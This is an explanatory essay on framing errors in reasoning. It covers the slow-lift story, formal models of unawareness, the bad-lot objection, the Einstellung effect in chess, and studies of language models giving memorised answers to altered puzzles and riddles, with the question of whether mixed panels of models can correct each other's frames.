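# Whether diverse models can correct each other's framing errors in reasoning

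## What is a framing error, and what would correct one?

A framing error is a mistake in how a reasoner sets up a problem, rather than in how they solve it. Someone who makes one can calculate correctly, argue validly and still miss the right answer because they never considered it. People usually try to catch these errors by asking someone else to look at the problem. A developer can now do the same with language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, by giving one company's model the work of another's, which takes seconds. Whether this helps depends on whether differently trained models leave out different things, and on what happens once one model's output includes something another's left out.

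### The slow lift

In the standard illustration, tenants of an office building complain that the lift is slow, and several threaten to break their leases. Most people suggest a new lift, a stronger motor or a better control algorithm. Wedell-Wedellsborg (2017), in *Are You Solving the Right Problems?*, calls such a cluster of remedies a "solution space". They all share one assumption about what the problem is. He reports that building managers suggest hanging mirrors beside the lift, because people who look at themselves lose track of the time and complain less.

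The story may well be a fable. The Durango Herald's *What you hate about waiting in line isn't the wait at all* sets it in 1950s Manhattan and leaves open whether it happened. Maister (1985), in *The Psychology of Waiting Lines*, says it happened to a hotel group. In a column from INFORMS (2010), the operations researchers' society, an analyst admits that nobody now knows who had the idea. The story doesn't prove anything about how people or models reason, but it is useful for defining terms.

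A *frame* is the question, variables, assumptions and candidate answers that a reasoner takes as given while working on a problem. For the lift engineers, the question is how to shorten the wait, the variable is waiting time, the assumption is that the length of the wait is what bothers tenants, and the candidates are motors, algorithms and extra lifts. A *framing error* is a fault in the frame itself, so that correct reasoning within it still misses the right answer. In the systems theorist Russell Ackoff's version of the story, quoted in the blog post *Ackoff's lift and Rory Sutherland's fantasy…* (2020), the engineers consider adding lifts, buying faster ones and installing computer controls, find none of these satisfactory, and declare the problem unsolvable. Nothing in the story suggests that they miscalculated. A young psychologist from the personnel department then decides that the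 problem is boredom and suggests the mirrors.

Wedell-Wedellsborg's own version is less clear-cut, because he grants that a new lift would probably work. He also adds another frame, in which too many people want the lift at once and staggering lunch breaks would help. In his version, the speed frame leads to an expensive solution, but calling it an error would be too strong. A frame is therefore faulty only relative to a goal, and only if no solution within it would reach that goal. The engineers have made a framing error if the owner wants the complaints to stop and cannot speed up the lift. But if the passengers are surgeons who need to reach an operating theatre quickly, the person who proposes mirrors has made the error.

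An *execution error* is a slip of calculation, logic or recall within an adequate frame. Suppose better controls would have cut the wait enough, but an engineer rejected them because of a misplaced decimal point. A colleague who checks the arithmetic will find that mistake, but the same check won't lead anyone to the idea of mirrors.

Writers on human error make a similar distinction. According to *What do family physicians consider an error?*, the most common definition in the medical literature covers both failing to carry out a planned action as intended and using a wrong plan. The definition derives from the psychologist James Reason, who called the wrong plan a "mistake". *Learning from errors and failure in educational contexts* lists missing knowledge, misconceptions and a plan that does not suit the situation among the sources of such mistakes. Reason's term is broader than "framing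 error", though, because it also covers choosing a wrong plan within an adequate frame. For example, an engineer who has mirrors on the list and everything needed to compare them with a motor, but picks the motor through bad logic, has made a mistake in Reason's sense but an execution error in the sense used here.

A *framing effect* differs from a framing error. It is a change of answer caused by different wording of the same facts. The owner may leave the lift alone if he hears that two thirds of passengers wait less than a minute, but order a new one if he hears that one third wait a minute or more. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) gives the classic demonstration, in which people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance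 of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of the 152 people given this wording, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 people read the same options worded as deaths (400 die for certain, or a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that 600 do), and 78% took the gamble. Both groups saw both options. A framing effect shows that a reasoner is sensitive to presentation, which can happen even when the frame leaves nothing out. Later experiments measure such effects in language models too, but their results do not automatically carry over to framing errors.

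A framing error also differs from a plain lack of knowledge. The owner may not know how many people use the lift at nine in the morning, but he knows that there is such a number and can send someone to count. The engineers' frame leaves out mirrors altogether, even though every engineer has presumably been bored in a queue and has looked in a mirror. They have the facts they need but don't apply them to the question. Theorists use the word *unawareness* for not having a possibility in mind at all, as opposed to being uncertain about it, and have formal models of it. Ignorance can still cause a framing error, as when nobody in the room has learned that a wait feels shorter when people have something to do. Telling them to think harder is then unlikely to help, but bringing in someone who knows this might.

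### Propose, recognise, adopt

Correcting a framing error takes three steps: *proposing* the possibility that the frame excludes, *recognising* that it is better than what the frame contains, and *adopting* it in the final answer. Any of these steps can fail on its own.

Ackoff's engineers fail at the first. The owner would have readily accepted mirrors, but nobody suggested them until the psychologist did. One of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments fits this better than their disease problem does. They gave 150 people two choices to make together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The most common pair of answers, chosen by 73%, was the sure gain with the risky loss. Only 3% chose the opposite pair. When the outcomes are added up, the popular pair gives a 25% chance of winning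 $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760, while the unpopular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. The unpopular pair is therefore $10 better whatever happens. When 86 other people saw the totals already added up, all of them easily recognised the better pair and chose it. The first group had not thought to combine the two choices, which the experimenters had done for the second group.

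Recognizing the right answer is seldom so easy. Suppose the psychologist does suggest mirrors, and the engineers score his suggestion as they scored the others, by seconds saved. In Maister's version of the story, mirrors substantially reduce complaints but leave the wait unchanged, so a judge who measures the wait will rank the right answer last, even while scoring every proposal correctly. The owner, who will install whatever ranks first, installs a motor. A judge who shares the faulty frame is therefore bad at selecting proposals from outside it, however careful.

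Adoption can fail after everyone has been persuaded. The meeting may agree on mirrors, but the consultant writes the report from last week's draft, which recommends the motor, or the owner has already paid a deposit on the motor. Volkema (1983), quoted in von Hippel and von Krogh's *Identifying Viable "Need–Solution Pairs"*, argued that changing a decision takes much more information than making it, so people become less likely to reformulate a problem once they have picked a formulation and pursued it. On a smaller scale, language models can also reach the right answer and then fail to report it. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025), which had models work out by reasoning what a piece of code would output, describes cases where a model's intermediate steps reached the correct result but its final answer was different. Those were execution errors in tasks with a fixed question,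 not framing errors.

A correction must be proposed, recognised and adopted, so its probability is the product of the probabilities of each step, given that the previous steps have happened. If each probability were a half, to take a made-up figure, a correction would happen one time in eight. Doubling the rate of proposals would only double the rate of corrections, and if the judge never recognises a proposal from outside the frame, extra proposals would not help.

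The proposal need not be a finished answer. Wedell-Wedellsborg describes a European company whose managers were planning a training scheme to make their staff more innovative. The general manager's assistant remarked that she had watched three management teams try such schemes in twelve years and that none had worked. She offered no alternative, but the managers then concluded for themselves that their employees had the skills and lacked the motivation. Wedell-Wedellsborg considers bringing in outsiders the most useful single practice for reframing, and he recommends people who understand the group's world without fully belonging to it. He thinks an innovation consultant might only have pushed the managers further in the direction they were already going. This is one anecdote from a man who teaches reframing, with no comparison group, but it suggests that an outsider's usefulness depends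 on whether their habits differ from the group's at the point where the frame is wrong.

### Where a language model's frames come from

Tversky and Kahneman held that a person's frame depends partly on how the problem is worded and partly on the person's own norms and habits. By analogy, a language model gets the wording from its prompt and the habits from its training.

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes the probability of each possible next word fragment. In the first stage of training, developers run the program over an enormous body of text and adjust its billions of internal numbers so that it gives higher probability to the fragments that actually follow. In later stages, called post-training, they tune the same numbers on example conversations, ratings of the model's answers and tasks with checkable results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written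 by more than 100 experts, notes that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during use, which lets a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. Two companies' models can differ at every stage, but they can also be similar throughout if the companies draw on the same web pages and tune towards the same tests.

In statistics, a *prior* is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing the evidence. For language models the word is used more loosely, to mean the leaning a model has from training before it is given a particular prompt. If motors come up in nearly every training text about slow lifts, the model will lean towards motors when asked about a slow lift. Researchers infer this leaning from what the model writes, because it isn't stored anywhere as a list they could read.

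A model asked the same question twice will usually give different answers, because it normally picks each fragment of text by a weighted random draw, and one different draw early on changes the probabilities of everything after it. Each complete answer is a *sample*. Samples from one model vary, but they all reflect the same leanings, so taking more of them may not turn up an idea the model rarely mentions. To use invented numbers, suppose one sample in a hundred mentions mirrors. Twenty independent samples then have about an 18% chance of including at least one mention. If the rate is one in ten thousand, even a hundred samples have only a 1% chance. A second model that mentions mirrors one time in five has a 67% chance of doing so within five samples. This argument for using different models rests entirely on the assumption that the second model's rate is high where the first one's is low.

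Developers combine models, or several samples from one model, in four main ways:

- In *voting*, several models or samples answer separately and the most common answer wins.
- In *routing*, a program sends each question to the one model that it rates as most likely to answer it well.
- In *review*, a model criticises finished work, either as the model that produced it but in a new session without the earlier conversation (*fresh-context review*) or as a different model (*cross-model review*).
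- In *debate*, as *Expertise-aware Multi-LLM Recruitment and Collaboration for Medical Decision-Making* (2025) describes it, each model first works out its own solution and the models then criticise one another's and revise until they converge.

A group made of copies of one model is a *homogeneous panel*, and a group of different models is a *mixed panel*. A mixed panel can help with proposing, but the other two steps depend on how the models' answers are combined. A plain vote among five models will discard the mirrors if only one model mentions them.

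### What a wrong answer does and does not reveal

Most experiments on combined models count how many final answers match an answer key. This count doesn't distinguish arithmetic mistakes from framing errors, such as overlooking a possibility. If the models in a mixed panel make arithmetic mistakes in different places, a vote will cancel many of them and raise the score, even if no model can correct another's framing.

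Some researchers sort wrong answers by type of error, but they have no shared scheme. *ReasoningLens* (2026) describes work on reasoning models' errors as coming from disparate perspectives and lacking an organised framework. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026), a paper on mathematical problem solving, uses eight labels. "Modeling error" (the wrong variables, equations or cases) and "prompt misinterpretation" are framing errors as the term is used here, and "calculation error" despite a correct setup is an execution error. "Conceptual error" could be either, because it covers both a wrong formula and a wrong overall strategy. For *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025), researchers drew 100 wrong answers per language and setting from one model's attempts at competition mathematics, and had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, label each answer with its most critical mistake. One label was for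 misreading the problem, such as computing an area when the question asks for a perimeter. An answer with both a framing error and a calculation error would get only one label, chosen by the second model.

The findings also depend heavily on the task. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) concludes that models understand the formal specifications they are given but fail to carry them out. However, its problems state their rules in full, which leaves little room for a framing error. *Model-First Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view, that a faulty representation of the problem is a primary cause of reasoning errors, and proposes that a model write down its representation before reasoning. That view is the starting point for the method and rests on an appeal to cognitive science, so the paper cannot settle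 how common such faults are.

An experimenter can avoid the sorting problem by planting the errors. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) took nine problems that a model had solved correctly, added one fault to each reasoning trace, either an incorrect calculation or an incorrect premise, and asked people to find the fault and identify its type. But a planted premise, by that study's definition, contradicts the problem or an earlier step, so a careful reader can catch it by comparing two lines of text. Rereading the question is likewise enough to catch the area and perimeter error. The lift error is harder to catch because the tenants complain that the lift is slow, the engineers' frame fits that complaint, and no line in their report contradicts another. To test for that kind of error, an experimenter would need problems whose wording carries the faulty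 frame, and would have to record separately whether any model named the missing possibility, whether any model judged it better, and whether that possibility reached the final answer.

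## Can a reasoner know what its own frame leaves out?

Ackoff's engineers would not have found mirrors on their list of remedies, however often they reread it. They might still have noticed that the list was incomplete, which would have been a reason to ask someone else. Economists, philosophers and psychologists have studied how much a reasoner can learn about the gaps in its own frame, mostly with people in mind.

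### A theorem about unawareness

Economists usually model knowledge with a set of *states*, Ω, each describing one way the world might be. An *event* E is a set of states. For example, "mirrors would stop the complaints" is the set of all states in which they would. The event ¬E contains every state outside E, and K(E) contains every state in which the agent knows that E holds. In the usual construction, each state has a list of the states the agent considers possible there, and the agent knows E if E holds in every state on that list.

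This language can express uncertainty well. The owner who hasn't counted his passengers lists some states in which the lift is crowded at nine and others in which it is empty. Unawareness is harder to express, because an engineer who has never thought of mirrors isn't weighing states in which mirrors work against states in which they don't.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, tried adding a second operator, U, where U(E) is the set of states in which the agent is unaware of E. They left open what unawareness consists of and only imposed some conditions on it. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, gives these conditions the following names:

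- *Plausibility*: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)). An agent who is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that they don't know it.
- *KU-introspection*: K(U(E)) = ∅. In no state does the agent know that they are unaware of E in particular.
- *AU-reflection*: U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). An agent who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of it.
- *Necessitation*: K(Ω) = Ω. The agent always knows whatever is true in every state, such as "either it is raining or it isn't".

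Each condition sounds reasonable once the meaning of "unaware" is clear. Dekel and colleagues give the example of a doctor fifty years earlier who was unaware of the possibility of AIDS. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she didn't know. But nobody asked, and she had no thoughts about it at all.

The four conditions together rule out unawareness altogether:

1. By AU-reflection, U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).
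2. U(E) is itself an event, so plausibility applies to it, and U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))).
3. By KU-introspection, K(U(E)) is empty, so ¬K(U(E)) is the whole of Ω. Steps 1 and 2 therefore give U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω).
4. By necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω, so ¬K(Ω) is empty. Hence U(E) = ∅ for every E.

Suppose an engineer is unaware of mirrors. He never knows that he is unaware of them, so the sentence "I don't know that I'm unaware of mirrors" is true in every state of the model. By necessitation, he knows whatever is true in every state, so he knows this sentence. But someone who is unaware of mirrors shouldn't know this, so the model can't contain such an engineer.

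Dekel and colleagues show that dropping necessitation isn't enough, though it may seem the obvious condition to drop because real people don't know every tautology. If the only requirement is that agents know whatever follows from what they already know, an agent who is unaware of even one thing knows nothing. A weaker condition, that someone who is aware of a thing knows trivial truths about it, gives an equally useless result, in which an agent who is unaware of even one thing is unaware of everything.

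They also work through a case based on Sherlock Holmes. A dog would bark if a man broke in, and a cat would howl if a dog broke in. On a silent night, Holmes concludes that nobody came. Watson misses the significance of the silence and still thinks a man, a dog or nobody could have come. He doesn't know that a man broke in, doesn't know that he doesn't know, and so on at every further level, which looks like unawareness. But if the modeller defines unawareness as this complete lack of knowledge, Watson is aware of exactly which event he is unaware of. This violates AU-reflection, so the model describes a state no person could be in.

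The theorem is about a modelling language, not about people, who are obviously unaware of some things. The economist Hart, whom Dekel and colleagues cite, planned a house without foreseeing that city regulations might stop him putting the driveway where he wanted it. The proof also assumes, rather than shows, that a reasoner cannot identify what it is missing. This assumption, called KU-introspection, is sensible enough, since naming the missing possibility would bring it to mind.

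Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to using each state as both the analyst's and the agent's description of how the world might be. An agent who is unaware of something should have less complete descriptions than the analyst.

### Smaller spaces for people who know less

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2005) separates the two jobs by using several state spaces instead of one. Schipper illustrates this with a firm worth $100 a share. The owner is aware of a possible lawsuit that would take $20 off each share, but unaware of a possible innovation that would add $20. A potential buyer is aware of the innovation but not the lawsuit.

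The model has four spaces of states. States in the richest space specify whether the lawsuit and the innovation happen. Another space includes only the lawsuit, a third only the innovation, and the barest neither. Ordered from rich to bare, these spaces form a *lattice*. Every state in a richer space has a counterpart in each space below it, which leaves out the details that the lower space cannot express. Whatever the true state is, the states that the owner considers possible lie in the lawsuit space. He is uncertain whether the lawsuit will happen, but he can't be uncertain about the innovation because his space doesn't include it. The states that the buyer considers possible lie in the innovation space. When the owner thinks about the buyer, he places her in the bare space, because he knows that she is unaware of the lawsuit and he is himself unaware of the innovation.

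The proof then fails at its last step. The sentence "I don't know that I'm unaware of the innovation" is true wherever it can be stated, but it can't be stated in the owner's space, so it doesn't follow that he knows it.

This gives economists a consistent way to write unawareness down, but it doesn't help the owner. Whoever drew the rich space had to be aware of both the lawsuit and the innovation, and if the owner saw the full diagram, he would stop being unaware. At $100 a share, he thinks he is selling something worth at most $100, and the buyer thinks she is getting something worth at least $100. Each knows a fact that the other lacks, and neither can find the fact they are missing by studying their own space more carefully.

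Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, object that the original theorem did not require this repair. Its proof needs the conditions on unawareness to hold in every state, but some states are in a model only to represent what an agent considers possible. For example, a model of rational traders who doubt one another's rationality has to include states with irrational traders, even if the economist doesn't predict that any exist. In Fritz and Lederman's three-state model, the agent is unaware of an event at the state that represents the real situation, and all four conditions hold there. KU-introspection fails at one of the other states, but this is not a problem if that state only represents what the agent considers possible.

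They then prove a new impossibility result whose conditions need to hold at only one state. Suppose that anyone who is aware of "not A" is aware of A, and that anyone who is aware of "A and B" is aware of each part. In a standard model, "the lift is slow" is the same set of states as "the lift is slow, and 1 = 1", so someone who is aware of the first is aware of "1 = 1". Since "1 = 1" is the negation of "1 ≠ 1", that person is also aware of "1 ≠ 1". But "1 ≠ 1" and "1 ≠ 1, and mirrors would help" are both the empty set, so the person is aware of "mirrors would help" and, by the same argument, of every other proposition.

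Fritz and Lederman avoid the problem by arguing that the rule about "A and B" fails for some kinds of awareness. They distinguish between attending to something, having the concepts needed to think of it, and being able to process it. In the Holmes story, Inspector Gregory has every concept he needs to think about a dog that did nothing in the night, but he isn't attending to it. A person who has never met the concept of a computer cannot wonder about the price of one, however hard they concentrate. The lift engineers are like Gregory, so it might be enough for anyone to point out what they missed.

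### The best of a bad lot

Dekel and colleagues rule out only knowledge of *which* event is missing. They find it quite plausible that Watson knows there is something he is unaware of. The engineers could likewise have said that there was probably a remedy none of them had thought of, without contradicting any of the four conditions. Deciding whether they would have had grounds for saying so takes a separate argument.

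Bas van Fraassen's *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) contains an argument that bears on this. Its target is *inference to the best explanation*, the practice of believing whichever available hypothesis explains the evidence best. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997), in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*, and Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, both restate it. It comes to this:

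1. People can only compare explanations that someone has come up with.
2. Even a perfect comparison establishes only that one explanation beats the others on the list.
3. Every explanation on the list may be false.
4. Concluding that the winner is probably true therefore takes an extra premise, that the list probably contains the truth, and the comparison doesn't supply it.

Dellsén illustrates the problem with a person who hears scratching and the patter of small feet in the wall, and whose cheese keeps disappearing. They think of three explanations: an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. They heard the noises correctly and are right to rank the prank first, but it is still very unlikely because mice, which they didn't consider, are a much better explanation.

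Several philosophers have tried to show that the argument fails. Peter Lipton suggested comparing a hypothesis with its own negation, since one of the two must be true. Dellsén replies that a bare negation explains nothing, so it would always lose the comparison. If someone comes home to a broken lock and overturned furniture, "there was a break-in" explains the mess and "there was no break-in" does not.

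Lipton's other argument is that scientists could not rank theories reliably unless most of their background beliefs were true, and those beliefs came from earlier rounds of proposing and ranking. So anyone who grants that scientists rank well must grant that they propose well too. Dellsén finds two meanings of "reliable" in this argument. A ranking may match the evidence, or it may match how close each theory is to the truth. When geologists first heard Wegener's theory of continental drift, they ranked it below the theory that continents are fixed, and their evidence supported that ranking. They were reliable in the first sense, but they were wrong. Reliability in that sense doesn't guarantee that any of the theories being ranked is true.

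Jonah Schupbach objects that any form of reasoning gives bad results from bad inputs. But the person with the missing cheese started from true observations and a correct ranking of their three hypotheses, and Dellsén concludes that the rule itself is at fault.

The best reply gives up the original rule. Alan Musgrave proposed that we should believe an explanation only if it is good enough as well as better than its rivals. Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, denies that justification depends on comparing rivals, and Davey, in *There Are No Bad Lots*, argues that the objection defeats only badly formulated versions of the rule. Dellsén complains that nobody has worked out what "good enough" means, and would rather weaken the conclusion, treating the best available explanation as a working hypothesis to guide the next investigation. An owner who took this advice might fit a faster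 motor to one lift and count the complaints before buying more motors.

### Fifty heads and a hundred runs

A reasoner can use statistics to test whether its best explanation is good enough. Suppose a machine tosses a coin 100 times and prints the results. The reasoner considers two hypotheses, which both treat the tosses as independent. One gives heads a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.8, and the reasoner initially thinks them equally likely. The printed results alternate strictly between heads and tails.

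Suppose a reasoner sees 100 coin tosses that alternate perfectly between heads and tails, and considers only whether the coin is fair or lands on one side 80% of the time. The sequence contains 50 heads and 50 tails, so its probability is 0.5¹⁰⁰ under the first hypothesis and 0.8⁵⁰ × 0.2⁵⁰ under the second. The ratio is (0.25/0.16)⁵⁰, so if the hypotheses started out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives odds of about 4.9 billion to 1 that the coin is fair. The reasoner has calculated correctly but made a framing error, because both hypotheses assume independent tosses, and 100 independent tosses of a fair coin would alternate perfectly only about twice in 10³⁰ attempts.

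The calculation does not show this, because every sequence of 100 tosses has the same tiny probability under the fair-coin hypothesis.

To test the hypothesis on its own, the reasoner needs a *model check*, which compares some feature of the data with what the hypothesis predicts. The number of heads is a natural choice. A fair coin should give about 50, with a standard deviation of 5, and the printout has exactly 50, so the hypothesis passes. But it fails on the number of *runs*, or unbroken stretches of the same result. Each of the 99 tosses after the first starts a new run with probability 0.5, so a fair coin should produce 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5 runs on average, with a standard deviation of √(99 × 0.25), or about 5. The printout has 100 runs, about ten standard deviations too many.

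So a reasoner can discover from inside a frame that something is wrong with it, if they pick a check that is sensitive to the fault. Most people who think of counting runs probably already suspect that the tosses might affect each other. The check also doesn't show which explanation is right. The machine may turn the coin over each time, or a software fault may be printing whether the toss number is odd or even.

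In the printout example, the only difficulty is proposing the right hypothesis, because one line of arithmetic is then enough to recognise it. Suppose the reasoner would beforehand have given odds of one in a million that the machine picks its first result at random and then strictly alternates. That hypothesis gives the printout a probability of one half, so it ends up ahead of the fair coin by about 6 × 10²³ to 1. Recognising the answer is harder in the lift example, because the engineers judge proposals by seconds saved, and mirrors would score poorly on that measure.

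A cautious reasoner might set aside 1% at the start for "something else". This is honest, but Bayes' rule can't do much with it without the probability of the printout if "something else" is true, and there is no such number until someone says what the alternative is. Lipton's bare negations have the same problem. The reserved 1% is still a reminder that the 5 billion to 1 ratio compares only two hypotheses.

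### How often is something missing?

The size of that reserve ought to depend on how often reasoners in similar situations have missed something. The philosopher Kyle Stanford tried to answer this for science. Van Fraassen had only pointed out that the truth might be missing from the list, and Stanford wanted evidence that it usually is. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation for the mixed record*, lays out his argument in three steps:

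1. In the past, scientists typically failed to think of alternatives to their favourite theories, which were successful at the time.
2. So present scientists are failing to think of alternatives to theirs.
3. Therefore nobody should believe our best present theories insofar as scientists reached them by elimination, that is, by ruling out every rival they could think of and accepting the one that was left.

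*Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) summarises Stanford's main evidence, which comes from nineteenth-century work on heredity. Darwin thought that parents' features directly caused those of their offspring, and did not consider that shared material might cause both. Francis Galton overlooked the possibility that a unit of hereditary information might be expressed or not depending on its relation to other units. August Weismann never conceived of a process that would leave a full copy of an organism's hereditary information in its specialised cells. Later biologists accepted all three of the missed ideas, so these were serious alternatives.

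Stanford's argument differs from the older one that most past theories turned out false, so present ones probably will too. A reply to the older argument might be that present theories are better tested. Magnus points out that this reply would not be enough against Stanford, because tests can only choose among theories that scientists have imagined. Stanford's opponents would have to show that today's scientists are better at thinking of alternatives.

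Forber and Godfrey-Smith, whose objection Ruhmkorff discusses, reply that Stanford's evidence is about individuals. Darwin missed something, but other biologists supplied it fairly soon afterwards, and far more people work in science today. Stanford answers that the range of serious alternatives looks unbounded, so even a large community working for a long time would not exhaust it.

Ruhmkorff's objection to that answer seems the strongest. All of Stanford's examples are theories that scientists later replaced, so in each case somebody was bound to have missed the replacement. Cases where scientists had already thought of everything that mattered would count against Stanford, but nobody can identify one with certainty, so the sample includes none. Ruhmkorff compares this to estimating how common tigers are without ever being able to record that a place has none. Even if people are bad at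 noticing tigers, it doesn't follow that there is always one nearby.

Magnus would keep a narrower version. Elimination is good reasoning when there are reasons to think the list of alternatives is complete, as when five people are in a locked manor and the evidence clears four of them of the murder, but it is risky when nobody knows how long the list should be. He adds that a missing alternative counts only if it was a serious one at the time. Special relativity fitted every observation a physicist could have made in 1785, but by the standards of the day it would have been a sceptical fantasy, and physicists would have been right to prefer classical mechanics.

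There is still some evidence that clever people often miss serious possibilities, but no reliable estimate of how often. The estimate should be easier to make for language models when an answer key exists, because a developer can count the questions on which none of a model's attempts included the right answer. On open questions, which include most questions like the lift one, a model's user is no better able than Darwin was to know what has been missed.

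### Looking for an alternative and not seeing it

Stanford suggests that failing to think of alternatives may be a general feature of human thinking. A well-tested example from psychology is the *Einstellung effect*, or mental set, in which the first idea that comes to mind stops a person from finding a better one.

In 1942, Abraham Luchins used water-jar problems to show that a familiar method can keep people from noticing a simpler one. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) describes some of these problems. In one, participants had jars holding 21, 127 and 3 units and had to measure out 100, which they could do by filling the largest jar, pouring off 21, and then pouring off 3 twice. After several problems that needed the same steps, they got jars of 23, 49 and 3 and had to measure out 20. Many did 49 − 23 − 3 − 3, although 23 − 3 is enough.

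Participants had solved earlier problems with a long method that worked. The next problem had a short solution and could not be solved the long way, and many of them declared it impossible. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* that a control group who saw only this last problem solved it quickly. The problem was easy, but practice on the earlier ones had stopped many in the first group from solving it.

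Bilalić and colleagues ran a version of this with chess experts. They asked the experts for the shortest route to checkmate in a position that contained a "smothered mate", a five-move sequence that every good player knows, and a less familiar mate in three moves. All the experts saw the smothered mate quickly and then said they were looking for something shorter. Those who didn't find the three-move mate then saw the same position with one piece moved so the smothered mate no longer worked. Weaker players saw only this second position. The table gives the share of each group who found the three-move mate, with each group's strength in standard deviations (SD) above the average player.

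| Players | Familiar mate available | Familiar mate removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| International Masters (+5 SD) | 50% | 100% |
| Masters (+4 SD) | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters (+3 SD) | 0% | 100% |
| Class A (+2 SD) | not tested | 63% |
| Class B (+1 SD) | not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average) | not tested | 0% |

When the familiar mate was on the board, International Masters did about as well as Class A players did without it, and Masters about as well as Class B players. The familiar mate lowered the experts' performance by roughly three standard deviations of skill, a gap so large that the weaker player would almost never win a game. Results were similar with other positions and when players were asked for the best solution instead of the shortest.

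Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, recorded the eye movements of new groups of Candidate Masters while they searched for a solution. None of the players who saw the position with both mates found the short one, although they reported that they were looking for a better solution. Their eyes stayed mostly on the squares and pieces involved in the smothered mate, and they spent little time on the squares needed for the short mate. All of the players who saw the position with only the short mate found it, and their gaze settled on the squares needed for it shortly before they announced the answer.

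Bilalić and McLeod mention five players who faced the position with both mates. When the experimenters told them afterwards that the short mate had been there, one insisted that it must be a different problem, because he would have noticed such a simple solution.

Five players is a small group, and where someone looks is only a rough guide to what they are thinking about. The experiment also tests only one part of a frame, because the players had the right question and the right rules but too narrow a list of candidate moves. Applying the result to framing errors in general is an inference. Within those limits, it suggests that introspection is an unreliable way to fix a frame. The players knew that a better answer might exist, because the instructions told them to find the shortest mate, and the second position showed that they had all the chess knowledge they needed. They tried to look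 elsewhere and sincerely believed that they were doing so, but mostly didn't. They would presumably have said yes if asked whether they had considered alternatives.

People can escape a familiar idea in some conditions. Bilalić and McLeod describe a follow-up by Heather Sheridan and Eyal Reingold with 17 expert and 17 novice chess players. When the familiar sequence was good but second best, the players' eyes rarely strayed from it. When it was an obvious blunder, all of the experts and most of the novices found the alternative. Luchins's participants, however, saw their method fail and concluded that the problem was impossible, as Ackoff's engineers did. Seeing why the familiar idea fails may help, and a strong chess player can do that at a glance. An idea that works passably, like the expensive new lift in Wedell-Wedellsborg's version of the lift story, gives no sign of failure.

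## Do language models notice a wrong frame, and does looking again help?

Strong chess players missed a short checkmate because they already knew a longer one. Experimenters can test language models similarly, because the models' training text contains many famous puzzles with their answers. Experimenters change a detail of a puzzle so that the famous answer becomes wrong, then check which answer the model gives.

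### Three ants on a triangle

In one well-known puzzle, an ant stands at each corner of a triangle. Each ant picks a direction at random and walks along the edges. How likely are two of them to meet head-on? Each ant has two options, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally likely patterns. The ants avoid each other in only two of these, when all three go clockwise or all three go anticlockwise, so the chance of a collision is 6/8, or 3/4.

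*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) changed a few words of the ant puzzle so that all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction". If every ant walks clockwise, no two can meet head-on, so the answer is 0. Models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families all answered 3/4.

Their arithmetic was correct, but their frame gave each ant two options. That frame was wrong because the word "clockwise" leaves each ant one option and the whole group one pattern. At least one model did notice the odd wording. It wrote that it would read the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", and then it solved the famous puzzle. This reading changed the question to fit a puzzle the model knew, though it is understandable, since "randomly pick the clockwise direction" is strange wording that plenty of people would take for a slip.

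The ant puzzle is one of 149 variants that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wrote by hand from 25 classic puzzles. They tested eleven models, which solved nearly all of the originals. OpenAI's o3 did best on the variants, getting 60% right. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, got 30%, and five open models got between 22% and 50%.

In another variant, a condemned man must choose between a room with raging fires in a fireplace, a room of trained shooters with loaded guns, and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three days. In the usual riddle the lions haven't eaten for three years, so they are dead and their room is the safe choice. All three companies' models still gave this recalled answer, and justified it by falsely claiming that three days without food would have killed the lions or left them too weak to be dangerous.

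The scores are noisy, though. According to the answer key, the fireplace makes the first room the safest, but a careful person could dispute that. Some of the "wrong" answers on the other variants may be defensible too. The variants are also an easy test of framing in one respect, because the detail that makes the old frame wrong is in the question, while the lift engineers had no such clue.

### Riddles with the trick taken out

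In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave the same items to people and to newer models. They took 30 riddles from the internet and edited each one to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. In the edited version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models answered all 60 items ten times each, and 100 adults answered six items each.

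The models got 84.9% of the real riddles and 50.7% of the edited ones right, while people got 50.5% and 80.5%. In 90.8% of their errors on edited riddles, the models had looked for a trick that wasn't there. Among people's errors on real riddles, 57.6% came from taking the question literally. So people also bring a default frame to riddles, but it suits most other questions much better.

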